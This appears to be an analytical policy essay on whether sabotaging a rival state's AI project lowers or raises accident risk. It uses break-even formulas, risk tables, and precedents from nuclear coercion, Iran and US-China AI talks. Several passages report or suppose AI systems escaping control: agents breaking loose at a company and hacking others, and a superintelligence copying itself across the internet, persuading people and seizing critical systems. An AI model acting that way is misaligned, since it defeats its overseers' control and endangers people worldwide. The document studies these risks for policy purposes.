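A nuclear standoff gives each side a way to stay safe that an AI race does not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares the two. Suppose a first strike has probability π of disarming the enemy, success is worth V, and failure brings destruction D. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, striking first pays only if

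πV > (1 − π)D

If a strike would work one time in ten, it is worth attempting only if the gain from success is more than nine times the destruction from failure. A state that waits survives, so both sides wait. But in an AI race, a state can hold back completely and still suffer the full harm if its rival loses control of the rival's own system.

### Accidents that stay local and accidents that spread

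Many AI accidents would hurt mainly the developer. A model could ruin its own training run, delete the company's files or wreck a power station it was running. An attacker might even welcome these accidents, because they would delay the rival again. When the attacker estimates its own risk, it needs to count only the accidents that could harm it.

How far an accident reaches depends largely on whether what is released can multiply. The anthrax from Sverdlovsk killed people only downwind of the laboratory, because the disease very rarely spreads from person to person. An influenza virus from the same building could have reached every continent. Software can also spread this way. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through a Ukrainian company's accounting software. It soon disabled company computers in dozens of countries, including some at Rosneft,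 Russia's state oil company.

A model that escaped its developer's network could spread too, if it found computers powerful enough to run it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to help it, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. Thieves could also copy the model's weights if a hurried developer neglects security. Anyone with enough chips could then use the model to attack a power grid or help design a pathogen, and the victims could include the country that carried out the sabotage.

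The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are the best evidence so far that AI accidents can spread from one organisation's computers to another's. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, quickly reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. It is much less clear that misbehaving agents could survive a determined effort to remove them. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

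The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes loss of control as a process that would probably be gradual. Other countries might then have time to protect their networks if someone warned them. But a state that had just lost a data centre to sabotage would be reluctant to warn the saboteur.

Chinese officials already describe American AI as a danger to China. *We’re all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state security minister wrote that it posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and the internet regulator warned about models escaping their sandboxes. Beijing benefits from making American companies look reckless, so these warnings may not show how worried it is.

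### A break-even test

Let p0 be the chance, without an attack, that the rival's project causes an accident that reaches the attacker. After an attack, the rival finishes with probability r, and a finished project causes such an accident with probability p1. If an abandoned project causes no accident, the attack lowers the attacker's risk only if

r × p1 < p0

Suppose p0 is 10 percent and the attack leaves the rival with an even chance of finishing, so r is 0.5. The break-even value of p1 is then 20 percent. If haste raises the accident risk of a finished project to 15 percent, the overall risk falls to 7.5 percent. If haste raises it to 25 percent, the overall risk is 12.5 percent, and the attacker is less safe than if it had not attacked.

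The next table gives the break-even value of p1 for a careful rival, a middling one and a reckless one.

| Chance that the rival still finishes | p0 = 2% | p0 = 10% | p0 = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% | Attack always lowers risk |
| 25% | 8% | 40% | Attack always lowers risk |
| 5% | 40% | Attack always lowers risk | Attack always lowers risk |

An attack on a reckless project is less likely to backfire, because the project's accident risk is already high and has little room to rise. If the project is careful, an increase of two or three percentage points in that risk can be enough to make the attack backfire.

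The two accident risks matter only through their ratio, so the attacker does not need to know either one exactly. If the rival has even odds of finishing, the attack backfires when haste more than doubles the risk. If the rival is 90 percent likely to finish, an increase of about a ninth is enough.

Covert tampering can raise p1 even if the victim keeps all its safety work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that a loss of control has to start with a malfunction, which may be misaligned goals or an ordinary fault. Its example of an ordinary fault is a set of odd prompts that made the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 respond strangely. A saboteur who corrupts a training run puts faults into the model. If the developer misses some of them, the attacker may have caused the accident it feared.

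The test also covers only one rival. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could have led the field, but disabling a careful leader does little good if a careless developer then takes the lead.

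### The attacker's own project

The attacker may have a dangerous project too, and the attack can change how the attacker runs that project. If the attacker was already ahead, a longer lead allows it to slow down, as in some of the race models. But it may expect the victim to retaliate against its data centres and hurry to finish before that happens.

Suppose that before the attack the rival's project has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and the attacker's has an 8 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 17.2 percent. The table shows this chance after an attack that leaves the rival with a 50 percent chance of finishing.

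| Attacker's response | Attacker's own risk | Total if p1 = 18% | Total if p1 = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 4% | 12.6% | 16.0% |
| No change | 8% | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Hurries | 12% | 19.9% | 23.0% |

The total risk falls if the attacker slows down enough, even when the rival rebuilds recklessly, but it rises if the attacker hurries, even when the rival's contribution has fallen from 10 to 9 percent.

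A rush seems more likely if the attacker started behind, since setting back the leader may only bring the two level. An open attack also invites harsher retaliation than a covert one. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Some governments would attack even if they knew it would make an accident more likely. Suppose a state values the status quo at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at only 0.2, because it expects the winner to dominate it. If the rival is otherwise certain to finish, with a 10 percent accident risk, doing nothing is worth 0.18. Suppose an attack leaves a 50 percent chance that the rival still finishes (r), with a 25 percent accident risk if it does (p1). The attack is then worth 0.575, although it raises the overall accident risk to 12.5 percent. Here, the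 accident risk would deter the state only if it valued the rival's safe victory at more than about 0.95.

This leaves out the danger of war, which is probably what would deter an attack on a nuclear-armed rival.

### What a delay is worth

Even an attack that hardly affects the rival's chance of finishing may reduce accident risk if safety research improves in the meantime. Let k be the factor by which haste multiplies the risk, g the share by which research reduces it each year, and T the number of years by which the attack postpones completion. The overall risk after the attack is then

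p0 × r × k × (1 − g)^T

Suppose p0 is 10 percent, r is 0.9, haste multiplies the risk by 1.5, and research cuts it by a fifth each year. If the rival finishes two years late, the overall risk falls to 8.6 percent. The risk rises to 10.8 percent if the rival finishes one year late, and to 13.5 percent if it makes up all the lost time. A rival that catches up therefore harms the attacker both by taking more risks and by leaving less time for research.

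The timing of the delay also matters. *Against racing to AGI* uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI development is safe as long as the AI's capabilities stay below the level the developer's safety methods can handle. Researchers improve those methods partly by studying each generation of AI systems before the next arrives. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation.

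Suppose a developer had planned to spend six months on each of four new generations. An attack stops it for a year, and it then spends three months on each generation and finishes on the original date. Its researchers get an extra year with the old models but three fewer months with each new one. That is a bad trade if the newer models are the dangerous ones, since work on weaker models may not carry over to them.

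Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during the pause. *Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage threats could therefore slow AI but not halt it permanently. A developer that restarts with better chips could move through the next generations faster than it had planned, even if nobody ordered it to hurry.

### Numbers nobody has

A government could estimate part of this calculation. Its engineers could work out roughly how long a rival would need to replace chips, and its spies might learn whether the rival had backups. This could give it a rough idea of r, although even the rival's leaders might not yet know whether they would rebuild.

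Estimates of p0 are much less reliable. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Gunitsky lists figures of 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. He objects that these are statements of personal confidence, because there are no past cases to calculate odds from, and that they create "an illusion of precision". All these figures also concern AI in general rather than one country's project, and a project could do terrible damage to a neighbour without causing extinction.

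There is even less evidence about how much haste would multiply the risk. Developers can count the tests they skip, but nobody knows how many disasters those tests would have prevented. Nobody can yet say how much a year of alignment research lowers the risk, either. The attacker's response is also uncertain, because the leaders who order an attack may not be in charge by the time the rival has rebuilt.

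The test can still help people find where they disagree. Someone who thinks an attack would usually end the project can support attacking even if a rushed rebuild doubles the danger, but a person who expects nearly every target to rebuild needs a good reason to think the delay would make the finished system safer.

### The argument over MAIM

The argument for MAIM here is that some projects are so reckless that stopping them is worth considerable risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. If several governments accepted such a risk, the combined danger would be very high.

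This supports the case for sabotage because it implies a high p0. But it also supports the accident objection, because an official who would accept a 10 percent risk to avoid falling behind might accept 20 percent after an attack put him behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat mainly at an intelligence recursion. An attack that stopped a recursion would easily pass the break-even test if the recursion were as dangerous as they think.

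The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, agrees about the danger but doubts that sabotage would stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides continued more slowly. Abecassis had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any exercise. He admits that the sample is limited, and players in a game don't have to live with the consequences. But if the exercises are realistic, r is close to 1 and most of the benefit must come from delay.

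MIRI does not reject force in principle. The essay opens with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, that countries in an international agreement should be willing to bomb a data centre that violates it. MIRI objects to MAIM partly because an attack on automated AI research would come at the last possible moment. It would prefer limits on chip production or on concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see earlier. Earlier limits would probably also reduce the accident problem, because a project's leaders would not yet have a nearly finished system to rush into use.

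Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that an attack would stop a project for long, and they add that it could start a wider conflict. The attacker would then face a war as well as the accident risk. A defender of MAIM, replying under their article, suggested that stealing a rival's weights could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft leaves the victim with no lost work to make up, but it puts a second copy of the model in another country, which might lose control of it.

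A different danger, raised in *Against racing to AGI*, is that states that constantly police and resist each other may want AI systems that seek power on their behalf, and such systems could be harder to control. The paper accepts that governments would probably want AI that favours them anyway, and that the extra time gained through deterrence could help researchers. It therefore leaves open whether deterrence would increase or reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

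In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can make a rival's project safer without stopping it. If other states threaten only the most dangerous methods, the rival has an incentive to choose less dangerous ones. A rival that refuses must spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research. Its refusal also gives other states evidence of its hostile intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state facing these consequences would pursue dominance regardless.

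Hendrycks and Khoja's argument works better for threats than for attacks. A state that has not yet lost anything can avoid sabotage by keeping people in charge of its research, if outsiders can verify this. Once it has lost a data centre, it may conclude that automated research is the quickest way to catch up. It could also pay to protect its sites out of its safety budget. Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss what a developer would cut after an attack, so they leave the accident objection largely unanswered.

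The later debate has not settled it either. In a December 2025 review, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. He also gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States presses on, which is when a hurried rebuild is most likely. Delaney does not include this case among the three main scenarios he compares, which are a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown and a race without sabotage.

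Two proposals from RAND would instead make countries better able to survive AI accidents. Mazarr expects a series of separate incidents, some involving serious losses of control, and thinks attacks on a rival's AI would not remedy them. He would invest in cybersecurity, disaster recovery and stronger infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and does not try to restrict the pace of AI. Better defences would reduce the harm from a rival's accident whether or not anyone attacked the rival, but they would help much less against a superintelligence that could defeat them.

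### Attacking every rebuild

An attacker could respond to the danger of a hurried rebuild by attacking again before the rival finishes. Repeated strikes may be one reason Iran has left its exposed enrichment plants in ruins. If strikes kept r low enough, it would hardly matter how careless the rebuild was.

But a small chance of failure each year adds up. Suppose an attacker strikes once a year, and each year the rival has a 3 percent chance of finishing a project the attacker has missed. Suppose also that each strike has a 2 percent chance of starting a major war, and that the accident risk without any attacks would have been 10 percent.

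| Length of campaign | Chance that the rival finishes | Break-even p1 | Chance of a major war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 71% | 10% |
| 10 years | 26% | 38% | 18% |
| 20 years | 46% | 22% | 33% |

If a rushed project had a 25 percent accident risk, a ten-year campaign would lower the overall accident risk from 10 to 6.6 percent but add an 18 percent risk of war. The campaign would be worthwhile on these grounds only if the attacker thought such a war less than a fifth as bad as the accident. Someone who expects a loss of control to kill everyone might think so, but someone who expects most accidents to be recoverable would not.

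The yearly chance of missing a project would probably rise above 3 percent. As chips and algorithms improve, a developer needs fewer machines to reach a given capability, and small sites are easier to hide. An attacker left with only missiles could also strike a data centre because it mistakenly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there, as *Against racing to AGI* warns.

Delaney suggests that governments that prefer mutual sabotage to a race should build data centres far from military sites and cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. But a state under regular attack has a strong reason to hide its machines among civilian ones.

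Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will hold for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint, and they do not propose permanent bombardment. Barnett and Scher consider the risk of war high in a world of sabotage threats. They also warn that even if the United States and China somehow promised not to dominate each other, both might rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

Repeated strikes also make it harder for the attacker to know when to stop. The attacks on Iran left inspectors unable to monitor its most valuable uranium, and a hidden AI project would be even harder to track. After several years of strikes, the attacker might not know whether its rival had given up or was about to switch on an untested system.

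## Combining threats with offers of safety cooperation

An attacker would not have to keep striking and guessing if its rival agreed to hold back. A threat might secure that agreement, but only if the rival believes that holding back will prevent an attack. A state that expects an attack whatever it does gains no safety by stopping its project and has a reason to finish sooner.

### Why a threat needs a promise

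The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if it also implies "if you stop I won't". Political scientists call the implied promise an assurance. Schelling thought assurances were harder to give when the demand was to do something rather than to stay put, because someone who moves back a mile at gunpoint can't know that the gunman won't demand a second.

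A simple formula describes the target's choice. Let q be the chance of an attack if it refuses, a the chance of an attack if it complies, C the cost of an attack and B what it gives up by complying. It should comply only if

(q − a) × C > B

Suppose the target would lose C = 100 in an attack and give up B = 40 by complying. If the chance of attack is 60 percent when it refuses and 10 percent when it complies, complying avoids an expected loss of 50, which is more than 40, so the target complies. If the attacker then builds up its forces and raises those chances to 90 and 70 percent, complying avoids an expected loss of only 20, so the target refuses, even though the threat has become more credible.

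Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that greater power often makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a strong state can carry out its threats but can also come back with new demands. To make its promises believable, it needs what they call a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping earlier bargains.

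A survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018 tested this. Respondents advised the US government in an imaginary crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam or pressed for more. On five-point scales, a stronger China made the threat about 0.45 points more believable and the assurance about 0.21 points less believable. A record of keeping the deal made the assurance 0.35 points more believable without weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

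Greater Chinese power still made respondents more willing to give in overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues note that greater power could have the opposite effect when a threat is already credible. A bombed state needs no more proof that the attacker will strike, so another show of force mainly makes the attacker's promises harder to believe. The public's answers about a fictional crisis are only a rough guide to how a government would behave, but governments have had similar doubts. Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 because Washington would not promise that he could stay in power if he did. Gaddafi repeatedly asked for such a promise, and got it, before giving up Libya's equipment.

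According to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. Pauly blames an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more credible also make the target less sure that complying will spare it.

The United States and China are much closer in strength than the United States and Iran, so their promises to each other should be easier to believe. But AI makes such promises less credible in two ways. First, a demand to stop one training run looks just like a demand to stop the next, and Cebul and colleagues expect states to resist more when giving way would invite similar demands. Second, the balance of power could shift. A state that has just crippled its rival's project is stronger relative to that rival, and a state close to superintelligence could hardly guarantee how it would behave after achieving it.

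### What the United States told its nuclear rivals

A state can also offer to make its rival's technology safer. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines American offers of nuclear safety and security assistance to the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) draws on Ding's study to explain why this was possible. Both governments wanted to prevent an accidental nuclear war, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how American warheads worked. The United States shared the designs because a safer Soviet arsenal was in its own interest,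 not in exchange for a concession.

Later locks were more complicated and more closely tied to the design of the warhead. The Clinton administration decided not to share them with China in the 1990s, partly because they might have revealed too much about American weapons. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended late in that decade amid accusations of Chinese spying. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites but again withheld the locks. Some Pakistanis worried anyway that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

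Russia received much more help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American scientists spent years working with Russian colleagues to protect nuclear material and improve warhead safety. Ding argues that this kind of contact matters most for complex technology. An official can explain a simple lock in a conversation, but engineers pass on much of what they know about a complex system by working together. They also have to trust each other enough to discuss it, while knowing what to leave out.

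Such contacts are hard to maintain. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026) says strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

### The memorandum of 17 June 2026

Iran and the United States tried to combine threats with a bargain after their war in early 2026. In a memorandum of understanding signed on 17 June, Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". It received some sanctions relief, according to *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours pressure on Iran.

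Within a week the parties were disputing what the memorandum allowed. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said inspections of the bombed enrichment sites were "going to happen" and cited the signed text. Tehran said it had made no such agreement, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026).

Construction meanwhile continued at Pickaxe Mountain. FDD called this a clear violation, arguing that any reasonable reading of the promise ruled out further construction at nuclear sites. But a government could argue that the status quo in June included the building work already under way, since the quoted sentence doesn't specify which activities had to stop.

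Iran seems to have been more careful elsewhere. FDD reports that satellite images showed no significant activity at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan after the signing. It also thinks Trump's repeated warnings had so far deterred Iran from digging out its uranium to enrich it further. A warning about one identifiable act may have worked better than a general promise, although Iran had done little at most of these sites before June either.

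By late July American forces were striking Iran again, and the exchanges between them were becoming deadlier. FDD had blamed the memorandum's troubles on both the construction and Iranian provocations in the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Gulf. Iran disputed the memorandum's terms, at least on inspections. Its president had said in September 2025 that satellite images could not show what Pickaxe Mountain was for and that inspectors should go and see, but CSIS notes that his government was keeping inspectors out.

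American intelligence analysts did not expect the strikes to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). They thought the two countries were stuck between peace and war.

The theory of assurances offers one explanation for the construction. Iran had reason to doubt that compliance would protect it. The United States had left the 2015 deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it, and Israel attacked in June 2025, two days before a planned round of American-Iranian talks. A state might want a deeper tunnel because it expects to be attacked even if it complies, or because it intends to break the agreement, so the construction alone doesn't show Iran's motive. Inspectors might have found out, but letting them in would also have shown Iran's enemies what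 to bomb.

FDD wanted Washington to demand immediate inspections and prepare to strike if Iran refused. That would have strengthened the threat, but FDD did not propose giving Iran any new assurance if it agreed.

### What one AI power could offer another

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could backfire. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They judge that verification methods and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than evaluations or shared infrastructure. The table applies their reasoning to five possible offers.

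| Offer | Would it speed up the rival? | Main risk to the state making the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Sometimes | Tests of cyberattack or weapons skills can reveal secrets |
| Incident reports | Very little | They show where its own systems are weak |
| Security against theft by third parties | Very little | Its own spying and sabotage become harder |
| Alignment techniques | Often | The rival gets a more useful model |
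| Verified limits | No, they would slow it | Inspectors learn about its hardware and site security |

Sharing evaluation methods can speed up a rival because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer a score to aim for. It would be safer to share software for running tests, or methods for checking whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model.

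To share incident reports, the two sides would need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and whom to tell. Reaching that agreement mostly means writing down existing knowledge, so it should do little for a rival's capabilities. Public databases rely on news stories, so they miss accidents that a developer keeps to itself, which are the ones a neighbouring country most needs to hear about.

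States could also agree on standards for protecting model weights without revealing their own defences. Countries already share international encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret. But better security makes access harder for everyone, including rival states. Barnett and Scher point out that a standoff based on sabotage needs security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt each other's projects. A state that helped a rival secure its weights would therefore weaken its own threat to sabotage that rival.

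Alignment techniques are the riskiest of the five to share, if speed is the concern. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. It can make a model both safer and more useful. A hurried developer would accept such a technique but might ignore auditing and monitoring methods, even though these would do more to prevent an accident. Sharing a monitoring tool spares a rival the work of inventing it, but running it still takes compute, so a rival that has just lost half its chips may switch it off.

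Verified limits would be the most valuable offer, because both sides could slow down without having to trust each other. Inspectors might confirm how much compute a training run used without learning what the model could do. The Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed surveillance flights but limited their sensors to an agreed resolution. But methods for verifying compute are immature, and a state that helped design them might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

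Barnett and Scher ask whether credible promises not to attack, or a share in the benefits of AI, could turn a sabotage standoff into a verified agreement. They leave this as a question for research.

### The American and Chinese talks

Two of the five offers are already on the agenda between Washington and Beijing. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Trump administration held a new AI dialogue with China in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

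Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two countries agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In the Chinese account, which Stan (2026) describes in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

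On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

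The incident channel is the less risky of the two plans. Sharing test methods might help China catch up, depending on the details. Trump has said that he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to keep the American lead. Neither plan includes a promise to leave a rival's data centres alone, so neither is an assurance in Schelling's sense.

Sabotage would also make the channel harder to use. If a Chinese model began to fail because American agents had tampered with it, Beijing could not warn Washington without revealing that the sabotage had worked. Beijing would have more reason to use the channel if the model had escaped and was spreading through other countries' networks, because Chinese officials would then need those countries' help.

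### Before an attack, with a threat, or afterwards

An offer can add to the reasons for complying with a demand. Let G be what the offer is worth to the target, and h the chance that the other side delivers it. The target should now comply if

(q − a) × C + h × G > B

In this example, C is still 100, B is still 40, and the offer is worth 20. The probabilities in the table are invented, but they reflect the argument that an attack makes later promises harder to believe.

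| When the offer comes | Chance of attack if it refuses | Chance of attack if it complies | Chance the offer is honoured | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any threat | 10% | 5% | 80% | 21 |
| With a threat | 50% | 15% | 60% | 47 |
| After an attack | 70% | 50% | 30% | 26 |

The threat is worth 35 and the offer 12, so only the two together reach the 40 needed. An early offer is too small for a demand as large as halting a project, but it would be enough for a smaller demand, such as agreeing to report incidents.

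After an attack, the target might still believe that complying would protect it if the attacker had given a clear warning, struck only when the target ignored it, and then stopped. In the last row, the target would comply if it thought the chance of being attacked again after complying was below 36 percent. It is hard to imagine Iran being that confident, since it was attacked both during and between negotiations.

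Safety help differs from most rewards because the giver benefits when the rival uses it. A state that fears a rival's accident should want the rival to audit its models, even if the rival refuses every other demand. Withholding audit methods would therefore also hurt the state that made the threat. It would make more sense to offer incident warnings and basic safety methods unconditionally, and to use chips or trade as the reward for stopping. The United States explained its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union without waiting for a concession.

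Ding's findings are another reason to start early. A state can publish a simple method the day after an attack, but contact between engineers takes years to build. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues. An attack would probably end many of these collaborations, so governments would need to agree in advance which ones could continue.

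### Objections to helping a rival

Critics can object that such offers reward recklessness. If only dangerous projects attract help, a developer has a reason to look dangerous. Critics can cite North Korea. In 1994, after considering a strike, the United States promised it fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted about eight years, but North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Defenders of the deal can point to the plutonium North Korea did not make during the freeze, while critics see a government that accepted aid and still wanted nuclear weapons.

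The risk of rewarding misbehavior is a serious objection to paying a rival in chips or money. It is a much weaker objection to offering safety methods that are available to every developer on the same terms, since nobody has to misbehave to get them.

A bombed state may also refuse the help, or suspect a trap, as some Pakistanis did. It would be more likely to accept help it could check for itself, such as published research or open-source software. The help could also come from a third country such as Singapore, whose AI Verify Foundation already provides a tool for testing AI models. Inspections would be the hardest offer to accept, since the inspectors' findings could guide the next attack.

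Whether an attack followed by an offer of safety help reduces risk depends on how likely the rival is to accept. In one example from the earlier break-even test, an attack left the rival with an even chance of finishing its system, but haste gave the finished system a 25 percent accident risk, so the overall risk rose from 10 to 12.5 percent. If safety help reduces the finished system's risk to 18 percent, the overall risk falls to 9 percent. An attacker that planned to offer help afterwards would need more than a 71 percent chance that the rival would accept and use it for attacking to be safer than not attacking.

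The same example shows how much safety techniques can help the rival's capabilities before sharing them stops being worthwhile. Once the attack has happened, help that reduces the accident risk to 18 percent is worth giving as long as it doesn't raise the rival's chance of finishing above 69 percent. But the attack and the help together leave the attacker safer than doing neither only if that chance stays below 56 percent, so the help can raise it only slightly.

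Many alignment techniques are already public, so sharing them would give away little. Chinese developers can read about reinforcement learning from human feedback without American help. It is harder to decide whether to share unpublished methods, particularly those that make a model more reliable at long tasks. A state that fears its rival winning as much as it fears the rival causing an accident would probably keep these methods to itself, even if sharing them would make the rebuilt system safer.
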